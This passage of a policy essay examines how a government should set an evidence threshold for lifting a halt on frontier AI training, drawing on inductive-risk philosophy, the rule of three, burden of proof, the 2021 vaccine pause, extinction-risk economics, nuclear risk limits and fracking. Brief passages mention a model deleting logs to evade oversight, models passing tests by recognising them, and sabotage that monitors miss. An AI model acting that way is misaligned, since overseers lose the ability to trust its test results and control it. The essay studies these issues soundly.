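All three readings show a clear excess of tumours at the two higher doses, so the pathologists agreed that dioxin is dangerous to rats, but they disagreed widely about how dangerous. At 10 nanograms, the excess over the undosed rats is about 35 percentage points in the 1980 reading and 16 in the 1990 one. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 reading couldn't all agree on how to classify the growths, so they decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that reading.

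A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, and the public may get too little protection, while treating them all as malignant will raise false alarms, and industry may pay for unnecessary rules. Douglas argues that pathologists have to consider which mistake is worse, because the slides don't settle the borderline cases. Hiding which rats received dioxin would have helped, but the two higher doses had visibly damaged some of the livers, which could have revealed which rats were dosed. Douglas accepts that values may affect how much evidence pathologists require, but she doesn't allow them to treat wanting a result as evidence for it.

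She finds similar choices before and after the slides. Researchers must choose a level of statistical significance, and a stricter level means fewer false alarms but more missed effects. They could reduce both kinds of error by using more animals, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. They must also decide whether a dose can be low enough to cause no cancer. The lowest dose in the Dow study seemed harmless, but a study with 50 rats per dose can't detect an extra cancer in one rat out of 100. Countries that assumed a harmless dose existed allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't, such as the United States.

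People who grade AI tests also face borderline cases. A model that deletes a log file against instructions may be evading oversight or making an ordinary mistake, and a grader has to decide which to count it as. If a failure rate combines thousands of such decisions, an official who receives only the rate can't undo them.

Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, focuses on the last step, when scientists report to policymakers. She argues that advisers have to communicate in a particular form, and that choosing what to say publicly differs from holding a private belief. Suppose a form has two boxes, for risks above and below 0.7%, and the panel believes the risk is between 0.4% and 1.2%. It has to tick one, and its choice should depend on which error would be worse. Rudner's answer to Jeffrey therefore holds, at least for advisers whose form has no option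 that matches what they believe. An official could avoid much of the problem by adding a third box for "can't tell".

Betz (2013) argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* that scientists can avoid these value judgments by claiming less. If the slides are ambiguous, they can report all three readings. If two models of low doses are plausible, they can give the results of both. If they can't estimate a probability, they can say which outcomes are consistent with current knowledge. They can keep weakening a statement until it is as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic. Under the IPCC guidance that Betz cites, authors give a full probability distribution only when the evidence supports one. With less evidence they give a range or an order of magnitude, and when they understand a process badly, they report that.

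Douglas objects that scientists must still judge whether their statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz replies that "we don't know" can be beyond reasonable doubt even when nothing more informative is. He seems to be right, and his method would have improved the dioxin debate, since a regulator who saw all three columns of the table could have decided how cautious to be. But a panel could also truthfully report that resuming training may or may not lead to catastrophe, and the official would learn nothing. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that no formal method can resolve the trade-offs in scientific inquiry, including the one between saying more and making fewer mistakes. How far a panel should hedge depends on what the official will do with a vague answer. Hedging also can't turn a range into a yes or a no. Betz would leave that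 to elected decision-makers, who then need their own threshold.

### Deriving a threshold

Let q be the probability that training is unsafe, meaning that resuming it now would cause serious harm that a longer halt would prevent. Let U be the cost of wrongly lifting the halt and D the cost of wrongly keeping it, each compared with making the right decision. If the government lifts the halt, it makes a mistake with probability q, so the expected cost is qU. If it keeps the halt, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is (1 − q)D. Lifting the halt is better when

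qU < (1 − q)D

which rearranges to

q < D/(D + U)

The right-hand side is the evidence threshold. It is 50% if both mistakes are equally bad, 1% if U is 99 times D, and 0.1% if U is 999 times D. The formula can also be used to calculate the ratio of U to D from a given threshold. A government that sets the threshold at 0.7%, as in the earlier example, is treating a wrongly lifted halt as about 142 times worse than a wrongly prolonged one, even if nobody in the government has made that comparison.

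Jeffrey did the same kind of calculation for a skater deciding whether to trust the ice on a lake. He assumed that an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, which puts the threshold at a 50% chance of thin ice, so someone who thinks the chance is 20% should skate. If the same ice covers water deep enough to drown in, a 20% chance is far too high.

Only the ratio of U to D matters, so a government doesn't have to say how bad a catastrophe would be in absolute terms. It does have to say how many times worse one mistake is than the other, which is still hard and depends on how much risk is acceptable for what benefit. The ratio can also change while the evidence stays the same. If a halt begins to delay an important medicine, D rises and so does the threshold. A panel that reported only "safe" or "not safe" might then have to reverse its answer without having learned anything new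 about the model, which is a practical reason to follow Jeffrey and report q.

The formula assumes a single choice between two options, but a government can also wait for more evidence. Waiting helps only if the evidence could change the decision. If the threshold is 1% and q is 20%, a month of tests that could bring q down to 15% at best would not justify lifting the halt. A government can also let training resume in stages. Jeffrey's skater "cannot arrange to fall in only part way", but a developer can begin with a small run. This is useful if a small run would reveal the same faults while doing less damage.

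When experts can't estimate q at all, Jeffrey discusses using minimax, a method from the statistician Abraham Wald. Before testing, the government would list possible rules, such as "resume after 300 clean trials" and "resume after 3,000". It would calculate each rule's expected loss if training is safe and if it isn't, then choose the rule whose larger loss is smallest. This requires knowing how often the tests mislead, but not q. Jeffrey called it "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism" and noted that nobody had explained when such caution is appropriate. Minimax still needs U and D, so avoiding q doesn't remove the value judgment. If no test is informative and U exceeds D, the simple choice under minimax is to keep the halt, however long it has lasted.

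### How many clean trials

Suppose the government chooses a threshold and asks how many tests without a failure would show that the risk is below it. If each test independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this rule of three to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A threshold of 1% requires about 300 tests without a failure, and 0.1% requires about 3,000.

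The 95% confidence level is a choice about how much evidence is enough. The formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* allows other levels, and at 99% confidence the two thresholds require about 460 and 4,600 trials. Rudner quoted an admission in a statistics textbook of his day that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

The upper limit is also more cautious than a best estimate. If every possible failure rate seemed equally likely before testing, 98 clean trials would bring the expected rate down to 1%. An official who insists on 300 may have good reasons, but she should know that she is adding a second margin of safety to the one already in her threshold.

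These numbers apply directly to q only if each trial stands for a whole restart. Most AI tests measure failures per task instead, which can make a test without failures look more reassuring than it is. A model that fails one task in 10,000 has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If people give it a million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 of them.

AI tests also tend to break the assumption that the trials are independent. To get 3,000 trials with less work, testers may write 30 scenarios and have a computer produce 100 versions of each, changing names and other details. If all versions of a scenario pass or fail together, the testers really have 30 trials, and the upper limit is 10% rather than 0.1%. Even 3,000 different scenarios may not be independent, because a model could behave well in all of them by recognising that they are tests.

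The trials should also resemble the situations that matter. An attacker searches for the one request in 10,000 that works and then repeats it, rather than choosing requests at random. Developers sensibly fix whatever a test reveals and run the test again, but this makes the problem worse, because the new clean results show mainly that the known faults are gone. If testers count the failure instead, they need about 470 trials with one failure to support the same 1% limit as 300 trials with none.

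Medical researchers have long known that a clean record can mislead. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. Similarly, a monitor that can't recognise sabotage will record 3,000 clean trials no matter how often the model commits sabotage.

The rule of three is therefore most useful for rejecting claims. If a company says that 200 clean trials show the risk is below 0.1%, the arithmetic is enough to reject the claim, because even independent and representative trials would be consistent with a risk as high as 1.5%. But 3,000 clean trials establish a risk below 0.1% only if they were independent and representative, and a panel has to judge the argument that they were.

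### The burden of proof

In law, the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If developers must show that training is safe, the halt continues until they do, but if others must show that it is dangerous, training resumes unless they succeed. The evidence on frontier AI is so weak that who bears the burden could easily decide whether training resumes.

Whoever bears the burden of proof must meet a standard of proof, which acts as a probability threshold. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not. If opponents of a restart had to meet that standard, training would resume unless q was above 50%, which makes sense only if wrongly prolonging a halt is as bad as wrongly lifting it. If they had to prove danger with 99% confidence, training would resume even at a q of 98%, as though wrongly prolonging the halt were 99 times worse. Hardly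 anyone believes this about a possible catastrophe, but people who want proof of danger before supporting a halt are assuming something like it.

American law has placed the burden of proof sometimes on companies and sometimes on regulators. Since 1938, drug companies have had to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA had to show that a chemical already on the market posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. The agency spent ten years building its case against asbestos and banned most uses in 1989, but a federal court overturned most of the ban two years later.

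There is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on AI developers, who have the models, the training records and the staff who understand them. If outsiders had to prove danger, a company would have little reason to look for it and some reason not to. The argument against is that nobody may be able to prove safety, in which case the halt becomes a ban. Supporters of a ban may accept that, but a government that intends the halt to be temporary should set a standard that developers could in principle meet. It could also shift the burden once a developer had passed a set of agreed tests, so that anyone who wanted to prolong the halt would have to identify a specific danger the tests had missed.

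Betz suggests in a footnote that a burden of proof, when scientists use it to draw conclusions, is a purely scientific standard, like a preference for accurate data. That may be true in a dispute about dinosaurs, where a mistake hurts nobody. In a decision to restart training, the burden determines whether the public or the developers and their customers suffer when the evidence is inconclusive, so someone with political authority should assign it.

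### The vaccine pause of April 2021

In 2021, American health agencies had to answer many of these questions within ten days. Johnson & Johnson's single-dose COVID-19 vaccine had been in use for about six weeks when doctors reported six cases, all in women, of a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot in the veins that drain the brain, along with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. On 13 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended pausing use of the vaccine.

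Six cases among about seven million doses did not prove that the vaccine had caused the clots. The agencies paused anyway, which put the burden of proof on showing that the vaccine was safe. They could justify this because D was fairly small, since most Americans could get one of two other vaccines. U might have been large, because doctors could have missed many cases, and heparin, the standard treatment for clots, could make this kind worse.

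During the pause, the count rose to 15 confirmed cases among 7.98 million doses by 21 April, under a slightly broader definition that included clots elsewhere in the body (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021, *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*). Three of the patients had died and seven were still in hospital. Thirteen were women aged 18 to 49, a rate of 7 per million doses in that group, compared with 0.9 per million among women aged 50 and over.

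The case for resuming nevertheless became stronger, because the agencies now knew roughly how large the risk was, who faced it and how to treat it. CDC could compare that risk with the harm the vaccine would prevent. These are its estimates per million doses for one month after the pause.

| Group | Clotting cases expected | COVID-19 intensive care admissions prevented | COVID-19 deaths prevented |
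|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–49 | 7 | 56 | 6 |
| Women aged 50 and over | 1 | 661 | 394 |
| Men aged 18–49 | 1 | 51 | 6 |
| Men aged 50 and over | 0 | 760 | 471 |

The case for vaccinating older people is overwhelming, but for younger women the benefits and risks are closer. If a fifth of clotting cases are fatal, as they were among the first 15, seven cases would mean one or two deaths, compared with six deaths prevented. The estimates also compare the vaccine with no vaccine, so they don't show what a young woman would gain by choosing it over another.

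According to ACIP's *Summary Report* (2021), the minutes of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises CDC, one group of experts assessed the safety data, another weighed the risks against the benefits, and the full committee then made the recommendation. At the committee's meeting on 23 April, a Johnson & Johnson representative said that more than 200,000 people had received the company's Ebola vaccine, which uses the same modified virus, without any such clots. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate of up to 15 per million, about twice the rate the agencies had already found in younger women, so it could not have settled the question.

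The committee voted 10 to 4, with one member recusing herself, to keep recommending the vaccine for all adults, and the FDA added a warning about clots. MacNeil and colleagues explain that the four who voted no wanted stronger language about the risk to women under 50. The members had the same case counts but disagreed about how to act on the danger to one group. They had also considered limiting the vaccine to people 50 and over. That would have cut the expected clotting cases over six months from 26 to 2, but it would have prevented at most 257 COVID-19 deaths instead of up to 1,435. It would also have made vaccination harder for homeless and homebound people, for whom a single dose was especially useful.

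The agencies lifted the pause although nobody had shown that the vaccine was harmless. In its new warning, the FDA called a causal link "plausible", so the agencies were more convinced of the danger when they lifted the pause than when they imposed it. The pause also made Americans less willing to take this vaccine, with the share falling from 49% before the pause to 19% on 19 April, though survey results conflicted on whether it made people warier of vaccines in general.

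Other countries faced similar evidence about AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses a related technology and seemed to cause the same kind of clot. *COVID-19, Vaccines, and Thrombotic Events* describes how several European countries suspended it in mid-March 2021. Within days the European Medicines Agency concluded that a link was possible and allowed the vaccine's use to continue with a warning. In April Britain kept using it but advised offering people under 30 an alternative where one was available. Denmark dropped it that month, and left Johnson & Johnson's vaccine out of its national programme in May. Danish officials said that they had the epidemic under control and could use other vaccines, and that they might have decided differently in a worse outbreak.

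The American committee's safety group had heard that countries differed over AstraZeneca because each had assessed the benefits and risks for itself. In the formula, D was lower for Denmark than for a country with full hospitals and no other vaccine, so Denmark could reasonably stop at a level of risk that another country should accept. The United States later moved in the same direction. In December 2021, when other vaccines were plentiful, the committee recommended the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's, according to *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022).

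## How much risk is acceptable, and for what benefit

Even if every expert agrees on the probability of catastrophe, a government deciding whether to lift a halt on AI training still has to ask what benefit would come from taking the risk, as Denmark did when it chose its vaccines. The answer can depend on a single assumption that no experiment can test.

### The hypothetical panel's lives saved and lost

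In the earlier example, a panel of scientists put the chance of a permanent catastrophe at 1% if training resumes now and 0.5% if the government waits a year. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, waiting saves an expected 40 million lives (0.5% of 8 billion).

If the next models would lead to new medicines, waiting also means that people die whom those medicines would have saved. The government should wait if 10 million people would die this way but resume if 60 million would, at least if it counts only people alive today.

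| Lives lost through a year's delay | Lives at stake in a catastrophe | Expected lives saved by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8 billion | 40 million | Wait |
| 60 million | 8 billion | 40 million | Resume |
| 60 million | 12 billion | 60 million | Equal |
| 60 million | 20 billion | 100 million | Wait |

The last two rows include people who have not been born yet, since extinction would prevent them from being born. The answer changes at 12 billion lives, only 4 billion more than are alive today. About 130 million babies are born each year, so a government that also counted everyone due to be born in the next 31 years would find the two choices equal. One that counted births over the next thousand years would wait in almost any case where waiting lowers the risk.

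Some of the inputs are factual: the two probabilities, the number of people alive, and the number who would die because of a year's delay. The number of deaths is hard to estimate because existing models would stay in use during a halt on frontier training and might do much of the medical research anyway. Drug developers and doctors know more about this than people who test AI models for dangerous behaviour, so a panel of only AI safety researchers would lack some of the expertise it needs.

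Other inputs are ethical. Someone has to decide whether preventing a birth is as bad as a death, and whether to count lives or years of life. Most people who die in a given year are old. If the new medicines gave 60 million patients ten more years each, a delay would lose 600 million years of life. The 40 million expected deaths in a catastrophe would mean the loss of at least 1.6 billion, because the average person alive has about 40 years left. Waiting would again be the better choice, even without counting the unborn.

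Expected deaths may also be the wrong measure. Some people think a government should do more to prevent the patients' deaths, which are close to certain, than to prevent a catastrophe that probably won't happen. Others think the end of humanity is far worse than 8 billion separate deaths. People also disagree about whether a government is more to blame for deaths from a training run it permitted than for deaths from diseases it could have cured sooner. An official who announced that resuming would save 20 million lives would be taking a position on all three questions, probably without saying so.

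### Jones on growth and extinction

Economists have tried to work out how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs this risk against faster growth. He says his figures for the danger are "completely made up". His aim is to find out which assumptions matter most.

He starts from an estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to the average American, or roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it. One more year of AI then raises their consumption by 10%, while a 1% chance of losing something worth six times their consumption is an expected loss of 6%, so they should keep using it. If the yearly risk, which nobody can measure, is 2% instead, the expected loss is 12% and they should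 switch it off immediately.

Even at 1% they should stop eventually, because richer people have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further consumption. In the model, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon this happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to half of what it was if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

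With γ at 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total extinction risk of about 4%.

In a second version, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt the AI. These are the highest extinction risks they can accept under Jones's formula.

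| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Unlimited wealth adds little when γ = 2 because a year of life is then worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is set to 1. A year at today's standard of living is worth 6, and a year of unlimited wealth is worth 7. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually close much of that gap, so the main effect of AI is that people get rich sooner.

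Longer lives make a much bigger difference, because they offset the risk of death directly and don't lose value as people get richer. Jones also tried giving more weight to the future. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, this lowers the acceptable risk, since extinction would destroy more that matters. But if AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because all future generations would live longer too. Caring about the distant future therefore doesn't always favour caution. However, this result depends on the doubtful assumption that humanity would never find a way to lengthen lives without taking the risk.

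The table compares adopting the AI now with never adopting it, but a government considering whether to lift a halt can also wait. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. Adding a year of ordinary growth before people adopt the AI extends his formula to the panel's case. With γ at 2 and the panel's figures of 1% and 0.5%, waiting is better if AI brings only growth, but resuming is slightly better if AI also doubles lifespans. So a government that accepted both the panel's probabilities and Jones's view of wealth would still need to know how much AI would improve medicine.

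Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds pauses to the model more thoroughly. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code and found that a pause was the best choice for some values, which the original results had missed. A government relying on such a model would have to allow for such mistakes, as it would with a safety argument.

It would also have to choose γ. Economists can estimate it from how people save and buy insurance, but those people are risking their own money. Jones points out that poor people gain more from growth and would therefore accept more risk than rich people, so using a single figure for the whole world means ignoring a real disagreement. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, but notes that many people don't, and that their view could justify a lower limit.

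### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks a similar question about superintelligence but measures the benefit in years of life. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. Refusing surgery isn't safe either, because the disease will eventually kill the patient. In his main calculations, Bostrom counts only people who already exist and leaves future generations for separate work.

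His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If medicine adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

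The 97% figure is a break-even point for average length of life, not a recommendation. A group that took the gamble at that level would have a 97% chance of dying, and its average would come entirely from the 3% chance of a very long life. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. In later models he therefore gives less weight to years added to an already long life. He also allows for safety research to reduce the risk while people wait.

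One case in his results matches the hypothetical panel. If the initial risk is 1% and research halves it every year, people should launch immediately. If the initial risk is 20% and falls at the same rate, they should wait 2.6 years.

The advice to launch at 1% depends heavily on a simplification. Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which fits an average of 40 years left to live but would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, so the simplification overstates the deaths during a short delay about threefold. With the real number of deaths, resuming would still save more lives than waiting at the panel's figures, 62 million compared with 40 million. But waiting would save more if AI prevented fewer than about 65% of those 62 million deaths. For an initial risk of 5%, using the real death rate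 lengthens the best delay from about seven months to a little over two years.

Bostrom also distinguishes slowing down before a superintelligent system exists from pausing after developers have built it but before they release it. He expects safety to improve fastest during the later pause, because researchers can study the actual system. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to build quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years. If he is right, a halt on training comes at a less useful time than a halt on use. But this assumes that developers can keep the system contained while they study it, which the break-in at Hugging Face makes doubtful.

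Critics of Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* have mostly objected to its decision to count only living people and to how readers may interpret it. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter said the calculation had "close to zero relevance for policy" but expected people to quote the paper in favour of speed anyway. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider his perspective the whole truth about ethics, but that it may be part of a reasonable view and is worth examining separately. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent under present circumstances.

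The critics are right that the omission could change the answer, as the panel's figures show. But Bostrom states the omission in his subtitle, and most governments give far more weight to living voters than to people who might be born in a thousand years. The paper's confidence is more open to criticism. In the PDF, Bostrom writes that it becomes "clear" that people will live longer on average if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the forum version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes "plausible" instead, which fits the evidence better.

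Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would instead compare the danger of launching with the danger that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity during the wait. Binder makes this comparison in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). On the panel's figures, waiting a year is worthwhile unless those other dangers carry more than about a 0.5% chance of extinction in that year, and hardly anyone thinks they are that high. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be rational to take. He also found that selfish people who want to survive should accept even larger risks than those who care about humanity as a whole. This is a reason to be careful about letting the head of a company, or an elderly head of state, choose the limit.

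### Risk limits in nuclear safety

People have had to set limits for other dangers without agreeing on a formula. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out to say how safe a reactor should be, and it adopted its safety goals in August 1986. The first was that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life and health. The second was that the risk to society should be no greater than the risk from other practical ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to the other risks people face.

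The commission then defined "significant" numerically. For an average person living close to a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million. A similar 0.1% rule covered deaths from cancer. Engineers can estimate whether a plant meets these goals, but no engineering calculation produces the 0.1% figure. Five commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, chose it after public comment and a two-year trial.

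The American nuclear safety goals covered only deaths. The Fukushima accident of 2011 forced more than 100,000 people from their homes but caused no prompt radiation deaths, so most of its damage would fall outside the goals. A limit on AI risk that covered only extinction would have the same defect.

Britain set its risk limits after a long public inquiry into a proposed nuclear reactor at Sizewell. Frank Layfield, the lawyer who led the inquiry, recommended that the national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, publish guidance on tolerable levels of risk and invite public comment. The regulator did so in 1988 and revised the guidance in 1992.

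Britain's safety regulator proposed that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 should be intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. The public limit was close to the average risk of dying on Britain's roads. The regulator considered a risk below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a company may continue only if it has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Elected politicians set this duty in a 1974 Act of Parliament, and the regulator proposed the numbers.

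The British guidance distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". Tolerating a risk means putting up with it for a benefit while still expecting somebody to keep reducing it. That expectation would be a useful addition to a rule for resuming AI training. A government with a limit of 0.7% could require developers to take any cheap precaution that would reduce the risk further, even if the panel already estimated it at 0.5%.

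The 0.7% limit looks very high by these standards. It is 70 times the annual risk that Britain considers tolerable for a member of the public, and about 14,000 times the American goal for prompt deaths. The comparison is rough, because the 0.7% is a risk taken once rather than every year, and because those limits concern people near one site. A disaster that kills everyone also differs from the same number of separate deaths. In 2001 the British regulator suggested that an accident killing 50 or more people should happen less than once in 5,000 years at any one site. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed 8 billion people would have to happen less than once in 800 billion years. The regulator never intended the rule to be extended that far, and no evidence could show that an AI company had met it. But anyone who defends the 0.7% limit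 should be able to say what benefit of AI justifies accepting so much more risk than is accepted from a power station.

### Compton's three in a million

The best-known limit on a risk to the whole world may never have been set. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could start a reaction in nitrogen that would burn the entire atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago part of the bomb project, discussed it with Robert Oppenheimer that summer.

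In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published a magazine interview with Compton. According to Buck, he had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. The project continued to the first test in July 1945. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

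There are good reasons to doubt the story. Compton gave no such number in his 1956 memoir, where he recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Hans Bethe, who had done some of the early calculations, insisted in 1976 that the reaction was impossible and that nobody had ever assigned it a probability. A 1946 technical report by Teller and two colleagues compares how fast the burning air would gain and lose energy, but gives no probability. Buck may have misunderstood Compton, or he may have used a figure of speech.

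Even if the account is accurate, Compton had no authority to choose that number for the world. The project was secret, so people outside it could neither accept the limit nor object to it. The answer to Rudner's question about the bomb's designers seems to be that they never had to set a limit, because they became convinced that the danger wasn't real. A panel on AI training can't count on ruling out the danger in the same way, because the behaviour of future models is much less well understood than the physics of the atmosphere was.

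### Numerical limits for AI

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three of his students proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of superintelligent AI. *The Guardian* reported Compton's original limit as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure, which shows how little anyone had relied on the exact number. Tegmark hoped that a shared estimate from several companies would create the political will for international safety rules. Somebody would still have to decide what probability is acceptable.

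Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has suggested a limit on extinction risk of around one in 100 million a year, by analogy with nuclear power. He wants governments to require developers to show that they meet it, which no developer could do today. Even in the optimistic example based on Ord and colleagues' formula, the chance that the safety argument is flawed brings the total risk to about one in a million, a hundred times Russell's limit. Adopting his limit would in practice mean a ban until the science of AI safety becomes far more reliable. Russell thinks that an industry that can't meet the limit shouldn't be building these systems, but a government that wanted only a temporary halt would need a higher one.

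Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung took a more cautious approach to risk limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A limit might forbid an AI system from raising the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They left both numbers blank. Because nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably, they recommend that companies use risk limits to work out which abilities are too dangerous, then base most decisions on tests for those abilities. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to ultimately set the limits.

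In practice, companies still choose how much risk to accept. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to state the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable, with input from their home governments where appropriate. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies to define and justify their own criteria for accepting risk. Neither the promise nor the code sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Most of the companies' rulebooks instead describe a dangerous ability, such as the Critical level of hacking that OpenAI could not rule out for Astra, and list the safeguards it would require. Each rulebook implies some level of acceptable risk, but outsiders can't tell what it is.

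### Fracking in England

Between 2019 and 2022, ministers in England banned fracking, lifted the ban and then restored it, and one of them said openly that he was accepting more risk. In fracking, companies pump fluid underground at high pressure to break up shale and release gas. This can cause earthquakes. In August 2019, a magnitude 2.9 tremor near Cuadrilla's site in Lancashire led the regulator to suspend work there.

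On 2 November the government stopped fracking throughout England. According to the UK government's *Government ends support for fracking*, the regulator had found that nobody could accurately predict the probability or size of the tremors. Ministers said the moratorium would last until there was "compelling new evidence", but DrillOrDrop's *Fracking moratorium* (2022) points out that they never defined the phrase. The Conservative Party's manifesto that month set a higher standard, promising not to support fracking unless science showed "categorically" that it could be done safely.

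In April 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up gas prices, ministers asked the British Geological Survey six questions about what scientists had learned since 2019. Baptie, Segou and colleagues (2022) answered in *Recent scientific advances in the understanding of induced seismicity from hydraulic fracturing* that forecasting large earthquakes remained a scientific challenge. Even with the best available data, scientists could not identify every fault that could produce a tremor of up to magnitude 3. The review did not cover the benefits of shale gas or how local people perceived the risk.

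One question was whether the "safe" thresholds for tremors, which regulators use to decide when a company must stop pumping, were still correct. Baptie and colleagues replied that new research shows how to choose a threshold that makes an unwanted event, such as damage to houses, as unlikely as required, but they did not say how unlikely it should be. A panel on AI could give the same kind of conditional answer. The British Geological Survey's *Scientific report published* (2022) explains that the review also draws no conclusion about whether ministers should lift the moratorium.

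The new prime minister, Liz Truss, had already announced on 8 September that she would lift the moratorium on fracking. Her business secretary, Jacob Rees-Mogg, formally lifted it on 22 September, the day he published the review. In UK Parliament's *Energy Update* (2022), he conceded that forecasting earthquakes was still difficult, but argued that the war had changed the need for British gas and that "tolerating a higher degree of risk and disturbance" was in the national interest. He also argued that scientists needed more test sites to improve their understanding, since companies had explored only three wells in Britain. Some evidence about the safety of AI training likewise comes only from resuming it.

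Ed Miliband, then the opposition's energy spokesman, told Parliament that Rees-Mogg lacked the evidence he had promised and so was changing the safety limits instead (Parallel Parliament, *Shale Gas Extraction*, 2022). The London School of Economics also said, in its *Statement in response to UK government decision to lift the moratorium*, that the decision did not seem to rest on the Survey's evidence.

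Rees-Mogg deserves some credit for not pretending that the science had improved. Ministers are entitled to accept more risk when a benefit becomes more valuable, and he let people debate his real reason by stating it. But his party had promised voters that only new evidence would end the moratorium, and he replaced that condition without asking them. He also didn't say how much more risk he would tolerate.

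His claim about the benefit was also weak. DrillOrDrop's *Government says people living near fracking sites should tolerate more risk* (2022) reports that a founder of Cuadrilla had said the day before that fracking could not work at a meaningful scale in Britain and would not help with the energy crisis. Ministers had asked the Survey only about earthquakes, although how much gas the wells would produce, and how soon, are also factual questions. A government that accepts more risk from AI because it expects new medicines or a lead over China should have somebody examine those expectations as carefully as the dangers.

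The restart lasted five weeks, during which nobody fracked a well. Truss resigned, and her successor, Rishi Sunak, returned to the 2019 manifesto. On 27 October, the new business secretary, Grant Shapps, restored the moratorium in his *2022 Statement on Shale Gas Exploration*, citing the same review that Rees-Mogg had published. The earthquake evidence had not changed between the two decisions. The government again promised to wait for "compelling new evidence", and again did not define the phrase. The moratorium was still in force in autumn 2026, but Friends of the Earth's *Tell the Prime Minister to make the fracking ban permanent* warns that it isn't written into law, so a government with a greater tolerance for risk could easily lift it.

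## Whose consent a restart needs

When ministers lifted the fracking moratorium, people living near the wells bore the extra risk, while any gas would have benefited the whole country. Those residents could at least vote against the government at the next election, but most of the people whom a frontier training run might endanger can't vote against the government that allows it.

### Who gains and who bears the danger

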